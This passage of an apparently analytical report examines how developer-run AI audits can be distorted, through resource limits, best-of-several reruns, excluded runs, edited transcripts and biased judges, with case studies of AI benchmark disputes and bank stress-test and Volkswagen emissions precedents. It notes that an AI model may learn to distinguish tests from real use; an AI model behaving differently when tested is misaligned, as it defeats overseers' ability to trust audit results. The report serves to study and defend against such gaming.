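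Computing resources can also distort results. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes running the same model and harness on the same command-line tasks with six levels of memory and processing power. Under the strictest limits, 5.8% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors, compared with 0.5% with no cap. The agent's success rate was 6 percentage points higher without the cap. Up to about three times the recommended resources, the extra capacity mostly prevented crashes. Beyond that, it let the agent use approaches that needed more resources, such as installing large software packages. Even an honest developer therefore has no single correct amount to look up.

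Transcripts often show that a run hit a limit, but not what the agent would have done with a higher one. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model reached its token limit on about 81% of the hacking tasks it failed. The evaluators used the recorded runs to simulate different token budgets, and the results suggested that the model may have been using up tokens without making progress, rather than needing a larger budget.

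### Hiding danger and inflating ability

Whether a distortion helps the developer depends on the claim being tested. Too little effort in testing makes a model look weak, which helps the developer if the auditor is checking whether the model could help a criminal hack a bank, but not if the developer wants to sell it as a security expert. Generous resources and repeated attempts make the model look stronger. The auditor should therefore look hardest for signs of too little effort or too few resources when testing dangerous abilities, and for signs of extra help when the results will be used in advertising.

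The payment audit tests conduct, so an agent too weak to complete a payment can appear safe because it never pays a fraudster. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) describes a related fault in an evaluation of agents that prove theorems. A spending limit and an expired login each produced batches of tasks in which the model was never called. The system recorded these tasks as failed proofs, which understated the agent's ability. In the payment audit, the same fault would overstate the agent's safety, because no money would leave the account and every such run would count as a pass.

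*The Mask Is Not the Model* (2026) reports a similar near miss. Its method looks for a particular kind of fault inside AI models, and three models appeared to be free of it because they had loaded in a broken state. The error was discovered because the method also plants known faults, and it failed to find them in those three models. The equivalent check for the payment agent would be an ordinary invoice that it ought to pay. If it can't pay that invoice, its restraint in scenario 57 is worthless as evidence.

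### Repeating runs and keeping the best

Anyone who runs an agent several times will have different results to choose from. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, with three models and two harnesses. Scores from a single run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run chosen. They varied even at temperature 0, which is meant to remove randomness from the choice of words. Scores on individual tasks can vary far more. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), the same model scored anywhere from 0 to 0.679 out of 1 on one office task, although each run began from an identical state.

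Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model in Chatbot Arena. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. The margins of error overlapped, so the difference was luck, but a company allowed to withdraw the lower score would have gained 17 points without improving its model. In general, when several scores each contain random error, the expected value of the highest is greater than that of any single score.

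In the payment audit a low count is good, so the developer would keep the lowest. Let X be the number of failures when the developer runs all 200 scenarios once, with a 5% chance of failure each time. Suppose it runs the whole set five times and returns the best. The lowest of the five counts is above k only if all five are, which has probability P(X > k)⁵. Adding these up gives the expected lowest count:

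E(lowest) = P(X > 0)⁵ + P(X > 1)⁵ + … + P(X > 199)⁵ ≈ 6.6

A rough check gives nearly the same answer. The lowest of five draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, and 10 − 1.16 × 3.08 ≈ 6.4. The auditor would typically see six or seven failures instead of the expected ten, and report a rate of about 3.3% rather than 5%.

Choosing the best of several sets distorts the result, but fairly weakly. Suppose a customer will sign only if the agent fails in fewer than 2% of the scenarios, which means at most three failures. A single honest set meets that limit about 0.9% of the time. Choosing the best of five raises the chance to 1 − (1 − 0.009)⁵, or about 4.4%.

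Choosing run by run hides far more failures than choosing among repeats of the whole set. Suppose each run has a 5% chance of failing, and the developer reruns only the failed scenarios, once each, and keeps the second result. A failure then appears in the results only if both attempts fail, which has a probability of 0.05² = 0.0025 per scenario. Across 200 scenarios, the auditor should expect 200 × 0.0025 = 0.5 failures, and would see none in about 61% of such audits, since 0.9975²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61. The developer would need about ten extra runs, compared with 800 for repeating the whole set four more times.

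These figures assume that failures are pure chance and equally likely in every scenario, but real agents fail more often in some scenarios than in others. *SWE-agent* (2024), an early coding agent, fixed 17.94% of the bugs in its test in an average run and 32.67% if the best of six attempts counted. If every bug had been equally hard and every attempt independent, the second figure would have been 1 − (1 − 0.1794)⁶, or about 69%. It was much lower because there were many bugs the agent couldn't fix however often it tried. Likewise, if the payment agent always fails in the same ten scenarios, rerunning them changes nothing. The expected number of failures after one round of reruns is therefore between 0.5 and 10, and the auditor can't narrow that range from transcripts of one run per scenario.

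Counting the best of several attempts isn't dishonest in itself, but it becomes selective reporting when the developer doesn't disclose the other attempts. *CT0* (2026), which presents a cybersecurity model, argues that OpenAI's reports on its GPT-5 series inflate hacking scores by counting a challenge as solved if at least one of 12 attempts would succeed. This criticism is fair if a reader compares those scores with scores from single attempts. But an attacker can usually try again, so the best-of-12 score may be more relevant for judging danger.

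### Dropping runs as technical failures

Some test runs break, and the developer has to decide how to handle them. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified when it evaluated o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure difficulties. The missing 23 problems make up 4.6% of the test. If a model's failure rate is about 5%, leaving out that share of the runs could remove nearly all the failures.

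Suppose the payment agent fails in exactly ten runs and the developer excludes all ten as technical failures. The auditor then sees 0 failures in 190 runs. It can't conclude that the rate is zero, so it computes an upper bound, the failure rate p at which a clean result would still turn up 5% of the time:

(1 − p)¹⁹⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/190) ≈ 0.0156, or about 1.6%

A common shortcut, dividing 3 by the number of runs, also gives 1.6%. The auditor would report with 95% confidence that the agent fails in at most 1.6% of cases, when the true rate is more than three times that. The formula is correct, but it applies only if the runs went missing for reasons unrelated to their outcomes. If the auditor counts the ten missing runs as failures, it gets an estimate of 5% and an upper bound of about 8.4%, the same figures it would have got from all 200 records.

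Honest engineers can produce a milder version of this by examining some runs more closely than others. Suppose the agent pays the fraudster in 10 of 200 runs, and 30% of all runs contain a minor glitch, such as a slow tool, that has no effect on whether the agent pays. The engineers investigate only the 10 failures, find glitches in three and exclude those, which leaves 7 failures in 197 runs, or 3.6%. If they had applied the same rule to every run, they would have excluded 60 and found 7 failures in 140, or 5%. Checking only the failures lowered the reported rate by more than a quarter, even though every excluded run did contain a glitch.

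In a test of ability, excluding failed attempts as crashes inflates the score. An agent that solves 40 of 200 tasks has a success rate of 20%. If the developer excludes 50 of the failures as crashes, the rate rises to 40 out of 150, or about 27%.

An auditor who receives 190 files for 200 scenarios can easily see that ten are missing. Judging the developer's explanation is harder, because the same run can contain both a technical failure and a real failure by the agent. If the agent sends the money and the simulated bank crashes a second later, an engineer could sincerely call the run broken. *The Mask Is Not the Model* lists every attempt that produced no verdict, which at least lets readers judge the exclusions.

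### Changing the records and the scores

Developers have legitimate reasons to shorten records, since a long agent run may fill hundreds of pages and include confidential material. However, a summary can omit details the auditor needs to judge the agent. For example, "The agent confirmed the new account with the supplier and paid the invoice" suggests that the agent was careful, but the full transcript may show that it confirmed the account by replying to the fraudster's own email. The summary also omits whether the agent asked a human. An auditor who receives only the summary has to guess what was left out.

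Files can also change by accident. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* requires an evaluation to accept one fixed, identifiable file. For some of its older results, the only options were to recover the submitted work from the transcript or exclude the result.

A developer can deliberately change an audit's result by editing very few responses. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) gives an example from fairness testing, in which an auditor sends a model 400 cases, 200 from each of two groups, and compares how often each group gets a favourable decision. Each altered answer changes a group's share of favourable decisions by half a percentage point, so two are enough to hide a one-point disparity. In the payment audit, altering seven of the 200 transcripts would reduce ten failures to three, which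 would satisfy the customer. Careless editing may leave a payment confirmation with no payment before it, but careful editing leaves no trace in the text. This helps to explain why *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that self-reported evaluations provide "very little confidence" on their own.

Scoring can change the result even when the records stay the same. Many evaluators use a second AI model as a judge, and *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) cites research in which replacing the judge changed a benchmark score although the answers were the same. *FUSE* found that one of its judges, GPT-4o-mini, had a scoring offset of 7.9 points for models from its own GPT family. A human scorer can also change the result. Suppose that in four of the ten failures the agent sent the money first and asked for approval afterwards. An engineer who counts any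 request for approval as a pass will report six failures, and may believe that this is what the auditor's rule meant. The auditor can correct these distortions by scoring the full transcripts itself.

### When an honest result is about the wrong system

An audit may still mislead even if the developer avoids all eight distortions. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, which means treating one part of a company, or a simplified version of it, as if it were enough to judge the whole. They describe four ways this happens. A transcript can't reveal any of them, because the auditor or its readers are drawing the wrong conclusion from accurate records.

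Configuration drift can make an audit result out of date within days. Suppose the developer honestly tests the agent its customers use and correctly measures a 5% failure rate. To save money, it later sends a fifth of customers' requests to a cheaper model that fails 15% of the time. Customers then face a failure rate of 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 15% = 7%.

Portfolio blindness can occur even when nothing changes over time. If the developer has also built a version of the payment agent for one large bank, and that version is allowed to approve its own transfers, the bank learns little about its own risk from an accurate audit of the standard version.

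Brundage and colleagues also warn that components that are safe on their own can be unsafe in combination. For example, a second agent might sort the company's incoming mail and summarize it for the payment agent. Both agents pass the tests written for them, the mail agent because its summaries are accurate enough for ordinary business. But if a summary leaves out the line saying that the bank details are new, the payment agent treats the invoice as routine and pays it.

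The remaining error is to judge a company's security by its public service alone. The company may protect that service well with passwords, usage limits and filters but leave the storage for its model weights comparatively exposed. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without any of those protections.

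## AI results that were checked after the developer ran the tests

The payment agent's failure rate is assumed to be 5%, so anyone can calculate how far a distorted result is from the truth. Nobody knows the true figure for a real model, so an outsider who doubts a developer's result can only measure the same thing again or look for faults in how the developer measured it.

### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss-120b

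The closest documented case to a developer-run audit is the review of gpt-oss-120b, in which outsiders recommended experiments on copies of the model trained for harmful ends and OpenAI ran them. OpenAI concludes in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that even these copies stayed below its safety policy's danger threshold, called "High" capability, in biology, chemistry and hacking.

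The reviewers were METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang. OpenAI gave them an early draft of its paper, unpublished details of the training data and harness, and a one-hour question session with the paper's authors. METR also read transcripts from tests of o4-mini, an earlier model that OpenAI had trained in a similar way. METR therefore commented on the method before OpenAI applied it to gpt-oss-120b, and later judged the changes from OpenAI's explanations and the published paper. METR doesn't mention seeing any transcripts from gpt-oss-120b.

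OpenAI wanted only recommendations that concerned catastrophic risks and could be carried out within 14 business days with data it could obtain. METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as high-urgency. By METR's count, OpenAI implemented eight, including five of the six urgent ones, and partly addressed the sixth. METR says OpenAI counts nine as implemented.

OpenAI reports that the reviewers together made 22 recommendations and that it acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that reviewers had marked as high-urgency. These figures are hard to reconcile with METR's. If 17 of the 22 came from METR, the other reviewers made only five, so at most 11 could have been high-urgency (METR's six plus those five), not 12. Perhaps several reviewers made the same recommendation and rated its urgency differently. Readers can't check this because neither organisation lists all 22 recommendations.

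Several of METR's recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, a test in which a model must find the mistake in a laboratory procedure. It was the only one of four biology tests on which OpenAI's stronger model o3 hadn't already beaten the expert baseline, so METR thought it might determine whether a model counted as High. An earlier version of the test had overestimated performance, and OpenAI corrected it and reran every model. OpenAI also trained its harmful copy on laboratory procedures containing deliberate errors and added a similar test built from procedures that weren't available online. The correction would tend to lower the scores and the extra training to raise them, so the reviewers weren't pushing the result in only one direction.

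OpenAI declined three of the high-urgency recommendations. The one most relevant to a worst-case estimate was to give the model several attempts at each task in every test and keep the best. OpenAI had tried this in its hacking tests and expected little gain from doing it in the other tests. It also refused to drop ProtocolQA from its criteria, arguing that this would leave a major gap, and it saw little value in a proposed comparison with closed models that refuse dangerous requests.

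METR couldn't verify OpenAI's threshold for calling a model High. It asked for clear criteria, and OpenAI answered that it decides through a "holistic process". When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but didn't share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them. An outsider therefore can't confirm that gpt-oss-120b stayed below High, however good the experiments were.

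METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. METR says the approval process didn't change its conclusions, but OpenAI asked it to remove a reference to differences between the early draft and the published paper, because OpenAI treats drafts as confidential. The reference was in METR's discussion of the thresholds, so readers lost information about the only urgent point still in dispute.

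The review is good evidence that outsiders improved OpenAI's method, but much weaker evidence that the result is correct, because METR didn't repeat any of the experiments.

### Outside tasks that developers ran

Developers also run tasks written by outsiders without calling it an audit. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b with 350 unpublished virology questions from SecureBio. It also took 108 multiple-choice questions from the research organisation FutureHouse and rewrote them to require short written answers. It designed other questions, about biological threats, with Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience of dangerous pathogens. OpenAI had its o1-preview model grade the answers to some of these, after checking that the model's grades agreed with a biosecurity expert's.

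OpenAI documents the tasks much better than the runs. In its descriptions of these tests, OpenAI doesn't say whether the outside groups received transcripts. For the SecureBio and FutureHouse questions, it let the models browse the web, used a classifier to flag runs that looked like cheating, and had people review those runs. It doesn't say how many runs it flagged or whether it excluded any from the scores.

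SecureBio also ran its own evaluation and found that a harmful copy of gpt-oss-120b generally did better than DeepSeek R1, then the strongest open-weight model available for comparison. This was awkward for OpenAI, which wanted to know whether its release would make open models more dangerous. OpenAI then tested two newer open models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, and found them competitive. It was fair to make a new comparison when newer models were available, and in at least one of the biology tests OpenAI gave its own model an advantage by letting only that model browse the web. But OpenAI's reassuring conclusion depends on runs that only OpenAI carried out.

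The division of labour in one mathematics case was closer to that in the payment audit. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult, mostly unpublished problems written for Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) includes 16 runs of OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent "conducted by OpenAI and graded by Epoch". The agent solved 27% of the 290 problems in a single run and 49% at least once in the 16. It also solved 14 problems that no other model in Epoch's collection had solved. Epoch attributes this to the agent being the only one that could search the web. That is plausible, but Epoch gives no run protocol, so readers can't check what else differed.

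In the same article, Epoch admits that it meant to run GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting, but a software bug made all 32 runs use the medium one. Epoch could find the bug and correct the record because it operated the software. If OpenAI had made the same mistake with ChatGPT Agent, Epoch would probably have had to rely on OpenAI to notice.

Sometimes the developer also grades the answers. According to Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities*, the AI company xAI internally graded its model's answers to the USAMO, a US mathematics competition, "without much transparency". Epoch calls this practice common.

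### o3 on FrontierMath

In December 2024, OpenAI said that o3 had solved over 25% of FrontierMath, when the next-best model managed about 2%. In April 2025, after OpenAI released o3, Epoch tested it and found that it solved about 10%.

BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* gives several possible reasons why OpenAI's score was higher than Epoch's. OpenAI got its figure "in aggressive test-time compute settings", which means the model could do far more computation before answering. Epoch also suspected that OpenAI had used a more powerful harness. The results OpenAI published in December included a lower score that matched Epoch's, so the company hadn't hidden the weaker result.

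The problems had also changed. OpenAI may have used an early set of 180, whereas Epoch used 290. If the larger set included the original 180 unchanged, this difference can't explain the whole gap, because a model that solved 25% of the 180 (45 problems) would still score 15.5% (45/290) even if it failed all 110 new ones.

The model itself was different, which is probably a large part of the answer. OpenAI's Wenda Zhou said that the company had optimised the released version for speed and everyday use. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) supports him. ARC Prize, a non-profit that makes puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for AI, tested both versions itself. The December preview scored 76% at its lower computing level and 88% at its higher one, while the released o3 scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium. OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the two were different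 models and that customers wouldn't get as much computation as the preview had used. Even an accurate independent test of the preview could therefore have given customers little information about the product.

ARC Prize also had missing runs. At high effort, o3 returned answers to only 37 of 100 puzzles, and 82% of those answers were right. Counting the missing 63 as failures would have put the score at about 30%. The answers that came back first were more often correct, and the unanswered puzzles tended to be ones that o3 also failed at weaker settings. ARC Prize left the result off its leaderboard because the answered puzzles were not a fair sample.

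A more suspicious explanation for OpenAI's high December score is that o3 had seen the problems in training. Fortune (2025) reported on the controversy after OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath became public. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems. OpenAI has the solutions to all but 50 of them, for which Epoch planned to give it only the questions. Epoch had needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement, and many of the contributing mathematicians didn't know about it.

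None of this shows that OpenAI trained o3 on the answers. The released version's 10% score is evidence that it, at least, had not memorised them wholesale. A better test is to compare problems whose solutions OpenAI had with problems whose solutions were withheld. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports this comparison for a later model, GPT-5.4 Pro. On the main set, the model solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the rest, as one would expect if it had seen some answers. On the hardest tier the pattern reversed, and the model solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of the rest.

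Epoch says that neither difference is statistically significant. The main set has 237 problems with solutions known to OpenAI and 53 without, so at a success rate near 50% the standard error of the difference is:

√(0.5 × 0.5 × (1/237 + 1/53)) ≈ 0.076, or 7.6 percentage points

A gap of less than about 15 points could plausibly be due to chance, so the comparison could detect heavy training on the answers but would easily miss a modest advantage.

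An independent run also can't correct a fault in the test. In October 2025, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the FrontierMath problems. In June 2026 it released a revision that addressed errors in 42% of them, as it reports in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. OpenAI's and Epoch's old scores for o3 both come from the faulty version, so neither reliably measures how much of this mathematics o3 could do. Had the two scores agreed, many readers would have taken that as proof that both were right.

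### Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena

When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised a score of 1417 on Chatbot Arena, also called LMArena. Meta attributed the score to an "experimental chat version" of Maverick, one of the models, in an announcement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. The downloadable version was different. LMArena added it to the leaderboard after complaints, and a user quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* found it in 32nd place.

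Meta only supplied the model for this test, and members of the public voted on LMArena's site. The case therefore shows how much a developer can influence a result by choosing which version to submit, even when someone else controls the rest of the test.

Meta said that it experiments with many versions and that this one was optimised for chat. Despite its title, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* acknowledges that LMArena didn't expressly forbid customised versions and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. LMArena said in a statement, which Willison (2025) reproduces, that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to please human voters. LMArena also tightened its rules.

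LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, with the prompts, answers and votes. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted. The records helped readers understand why people might have preferred the experimental model, but they couldn't show how the downloadable model would have answered, so LMArena had to test that model separately.

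Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later gave a harsher account to the Financial Times. According to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*, he said the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". LeCun was leaving to start his own AI company, which gave him less reason to protect Meta and perhaps some reason to criticise it. If he is right, the problem went beyond one leaderboard, and no single model achieved all of Meta's best scores.

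Singh and colleagues found that Meta had also tested 27 unreleased models on Chatbot Arena in the month before the Llama 4 launch, or 43 including those on the separate leaderboard for models that process images. The Arena let some companies test models privately and publish only the score they preferred.

How much this added to the 1417 is unknown, because Singh and colleagues couldn't see the private scores. They simulated the effect instead, but reported a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions and only about 50 from testing 20. Testing more versions can't reduce the expected best score, so at least one figure must be wrong or the two must rest on different assumptions. Neither figure is therefore reliable enough to subtract from Meta's result.

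### A successful reproduction of gpt-oss-20b

Checks can also confirm a developer's scores. *In harmony with gpt-oss* (Mavrin, 2026) did so for the smaller of OpenAI's two open-weight models. AIME 2025 is a mathematics competition. The intervals show how much Mavrin's scores might vary by chance.

| Test and reasoning effort | OpenAI's score | Mavrin's score | Mavrin's 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
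| SWE-bench Verified, high | 60.7% | 60.4% | 56.2–64.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified, medium | 53.2% | 53.3% | 49.3–57.7% |
| AIME 2025 with tools, medium | 90.4% | 91.7% | 87.5–95.0% |

OpenAI had not published the harness or the tools that the model used in these tests, so Mavrin had to work out what they probably were. Public logs of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, contained 860 calls to an editing tool that nobody had given it. Mavrin reasoned that the model had learned to call this tool in training. He then prompted the smaller model without defining any tools and recorded which ones it tried to use. He built a harness that supplied those tools and used the message format from the model's training.

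OpenAI reported a score of 62.4% for gpt-oss-120b on SWE-bench Verified, but the model scored only 26% with the generic harness on the test's public leaderboard. Without Mavrin's work, an outsider might have accused OpenAI of greatly exaggerating. Mavrin attributes the 36-point gap to the harness. He is probably mostly right, but he reproduced only the smaller model's scores, so his explanation remains an inference for gpt-oss-120b.

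The agreement is also less exact than it looks in the table. Mavrin's intervals extend about four points either side of his SWE-bench scores, so the check would have missed a small exaggeration. In the high-effort test, when the model ran out of room for its reasoning, he reran the task until it gave a final answer. OpenAI may have handled such tasks differently.

Another difference is that Mavrin ran all 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, while OpenAI again left out 23. OpenAI's score of 60.7% on 477 problems means about 290 were solved. Its score on the full set would have been between 290/500 and 313/500, or roughly 58–63%, depending on how many of the missing 23 were solved. That range is entirely within Mavrin's interval.

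A researcher who knows the published score can keep adjusting a harness until it reproduces that score. Mavrin's results are more convincing than a single match because they agree with OpenAI's on two different tests and at two levels of effort. He could do this only because the model's weights were public, so an auditor with access only to transcripts could not do the same.

The agreement was more qualified for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in September 2026. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that the company listed the model's score on ARC-AGI-3, a newer set of ARC Prize tests, as 98.6% in its draft announcement and later as 99.99% in the published version. ARC Prize itself measured 99.9%, but only with a particularly powerful set-up.

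Other figures in the announcement changed much more. On one test, the score that OpenAI listed for Anthropic's model Fable 5.1 dropped from 87.8% to 78% within three hours and was 83% the next day. OpenAI said that it always verifies results before publication and that changes between a draft and the final version are normal, but that doesn't explain changes made after publication. Saving a dated copy first would help anyone who wants to check a developer's figures.

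### Which results get checked

An auditor can't estimate from these cases how often developers report wrong results, because a large gap makes news, while a researcher who finds a score to be accurate may not publish. Outsiders can also rerun a test only if they have access to the model, which excludes the unreleased systems for which a developer-run audit is most tempting. The cases do show that the choice of version or harness can change a score by tens of percentage points, even when nobody fabricates records.

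Most of these results concern abilities that a company wants to advertise. The review of gpt-oss-120b is the exception, because OpenAI could release the model more easily if its dangerous abilities looked weak. It is also the only case without a published independent rerun to compare with the developer's figures. The model's weights are public, but repeating the worst-case test would mean repeating the harmful training, for which OpenAI used its internal training software and specialist data.

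A poor harness can be harder to notice in a rerun of safety tests than in a rerun of ability tests. One made gpt-oss-120b look far less capable than OpenAI claimed, which prompted somebody to investigate. In a rerun of the payment scenarios, the same fault would make the agent look safer than the developer had reported, so the outsider would have little reason to look for it.

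## Bank, vehicle and social media tests run by the tested company

Brundage and colleagues say that outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework", given how that has gone in other industries. The most useful precedents for a developer-run audit differ slightly from self-checking, because an outsider set the test and the company only ran it or controlled the conditions. Bank stress tests, vehicle emissions tests and a large study of Facebook all worked roughly this way.

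### European bank stress tests

The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency, coordinates stress tests to find out whether large banks could withstand a recession. It publishes a baseline scenario and an adverse one, with figures such as growth and unemployment for each country. Each bank then uses its own models to project its losses and capital over three years, assuming that its balance sheet doesn't change. Supervisors compare the projections with the output of their own "challenger" model and discuss them with the bank, which can lead to adjustments. The EBA then publishes detailed results for each bank.

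Banks have good reason to want the test to project small losses. In 2014, a bank whose capital fell below a threshold in the test had to raise more capital. The 2016 test had no pass mark, but supervisors used the results to help set each bank's capital requirement, and a bank with a lower requirement can pay more to its shareholders.

Niepmann and Stebunovs (2018), in *Modeling Your Stress Away*, investigated whether banks had changed their models between the two tests in ways that kept losses down. They couldn't see the models. But the EBA publishes projected loss rates by bank, country and type of lending, so they could estimate how the projections of 50 banks responded to the economy, using this equation:

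log(l / (1 − l)) = α + β × F

Here l is the projected loss rate, and F combines growth, unemployment and inflation in a given country and year. β measures how strongly a bank's projected losses react to F, and α how high they generally are. Niepmann and Stebunovs fitted the equation separately to the 2014 and 2016 results to approximate each bank's models in each year. They could then apply one year's models to the other year's test. The table gives the banks' total projected credit losses in the adverse scenario.

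| | 2014 scenario and loans | 2016 scenario and loans |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 models | €254 billion | €237 billion |
| 2016 models | €387 billion | €179 billion |

If the banks had kept their 2014 models, their losses in the 2016 test would have been €237 billion instead of €179 billion, or about 33% higher. In a shorter account, *How EU banks modelled their stress away* (2018), Niepmann and Stebunovs put the increase at around 28%. They may have used the difference in logarithms, ln(237/179) ≈ 0.28, which is noticeably smaller than the percentage change for an increase this large.

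Each year's models gave the lowest losses on that year's own test. On the 2014 test, the 2016 models would have produced losses about 50% higher than the 2014 models did, so a supervisor who ran them on that older scenario would have concluded that the banks had become more cautious. A developer that sees all 200 payment scenarios before it settles the agent's configuration could tune the agent to them in the same way, and rerunning last year's scenarios wouldn't reveal it.

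The pattern also holds for individual banks. Model changes reduced projected losses most at the banks whose losses would have risen most under the new scenario with their old models. Some of this could be an artefact, because the estimate of what the old models would have projected in 2016 enters both sides of the comparison, with opposite signs. However, Niepmann and Stebunovs report very similar results when they measure the model changes on the 2014 scenario, which removes that estimate from one side.

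The average effect was modest, at 1.7% of a bank's core capital (mainly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses first). For the ten banks that benefited most, the effect averaged 15%.

An innocent explanation is that some banks had moved to safer borrowers. Niepmann and Stebunovs adjusted for this using risk weights, which regulators use to measure how risky a loan is, and the pattern remained. That adjustment isn't conclusive, since many banks also calculate their risk weights with internal models. Better evidence comes from the market's reaction to the 2016 results. Share prices rose more at banks whose model changes had reduced losses more, but so did the cost of insuring against those banks' default, which suggests that investors expected lower capital requirements rather than safer loans.

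Niepmann and Stebunovs call the adjustments "strategic" in the paper and write of "manipulating the results" in the shorter account. The stronger wording goes beyond their evidence, which shows a pattern in the projections but not what anyone at a bank intended. Supervisors would have struggled to catch the changes by checking accuracy, because the 2014 and 2016 models predicted actual loan losses about equally well, explaining 48% and 50% of the variation. Banks therefore had the same kind of freedom that Chou and colleagues describe for companies choosing among equally accurate models.

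### Should the supervisor run the models?

In the United States, the Federal Reserve runs its own models, with the same parameters for every bank, and publishes the results. Banks also run internal tests, but these stay confidential and mostly help supervisors judge how well a bank manages risk. Niepmann and Stebunovs, economists at the Federal Reserve who don't speak for it, think the Federal Reserve's approach probably leaves much less room for manipulation, because nobody can tailor the model to a particular bank.

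A supervisor can have its own biases, though. Niepmann and Stebunovs cite research by Bird and colleagues, who found that the Federal Reserve seemed to overstate the projected capital of large banks and understate that of poorly capitalised ones in order to discipline them. They also cite evidence that the American results became predictable, which can let banks plan around them. Among banks that took part in both the 2013 and 2014 tests, projected losses in the two years were almost perfectly correlated.

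There is also a case for bank-run tests. Covas, whom Niepmann and Stebunovs cite, argues that letting banks use their own models to determine payouts to shareholders would reduce uncertainty in their capital planning and make credit more available. Philippon and colleagues, who developed the method that Niepmann and Stebunovs used, found the 2011 and 2014 European tests informative, with no sign of bias towards banks of a particular size or type of ownership. *The certification role of the EU-wide stress testing exercises* reports that investors learned from the published results, since returns fell on average at banks that did badly and rose at banks that did well.

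None of this contradicts the evidence of tailored models. A test can rank banks usefully even if all the projected losses are too low. Likewise, a developer-run audit might correctly identify which kinds of fraud the payment agent handles worst but understate how often it pays. That error would matter little to an engineer deciding what to fix, but a great deal to the customer who will sign only if the failure rate is below 2%.

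European supervisors have since considered taking over more of the calculation. According to PwC's *EBA publishes draft stress test methodology and templates for 2025*, the draft methodology moved most forecasts of the interest rates and margins behind banks' interest income to a central platform run by the European Central Bank. PwC observes that this takes control over the results away from the banks.

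A bank uses its model to estimate loan losses, so changing the model doesn't make any loan safer. An AI audit tests the developer's agent itself, so changes to the agent between audits may really make it safer for customers. The bank's model is more like the parts of an audit that the developer controls around the agent, such as the harness or the scoring. Niepmann and Stebunovs's method would also be hard to copy. They had 50 banks that took the same two tests, and more than 1,600 published loss rates for each type of lending in each year. An auditor with 200 transcripts from one developer doesn't have comparable data.

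### Volkswagen's emissions tests

In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets the emissions tests for new cars, but carmakers run most of them and submit the results. The car stands on rollers in a laboratory and follows a fixed pattern of speeds that every carmaker knows in advance.

Starting with the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that could recognise an emissions test. According to the notice of violation that the EPA issued in September 2015, the software detected the test from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. It ran the emissions controls fully during the test but reduced them on the road, where the car emitted far more nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. US regulations call such a mechanism a defeat device.

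The cars really were clean in the laboratory, so nobody had to falsify a laboratory record, and repeating the official test would only have confirmed the result. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by fitting portable equipment to three diesel cars and driving them on ordinary roads. They were working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research organisation. In their 2014 report, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW generally stayed within the limit. Both Volkswagens had passed in the laboratory of California's air regulator.

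These measurements proved that something was wrong but not why. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update, but California's regulator found that the updated cars still exceeded emissions limits. The company admitted to the defeat device in September 2015, when regulators were refusing to approve its 2016 diesels for sale. By its own count, about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. An AI auditor with a voluntary contract would have no power to block sales if a developer kept offering technical explanations.

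The EPA then told carmakers that it would add tests under other normal driving conditions, but declined to say what those tests would be. The European Union, which had been preparing on-road tests before the scandal, began to require them for new models in September 2017. It initially let cars emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, so a new diesel limited to 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre in the laboratory could emit 168. The EU later tightened this allowance.

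Volkswagen's engineers had to write code to recognise a test, whereas an AI model may learn to tell tests from real use without anyone intending it. In both cases, an accurate record of the test can mislead the auditor about how the system behaves outside it, and examining the record more carefully won't help much. The auditor needs to observe the system in conditions that it doesn't treat as a test.

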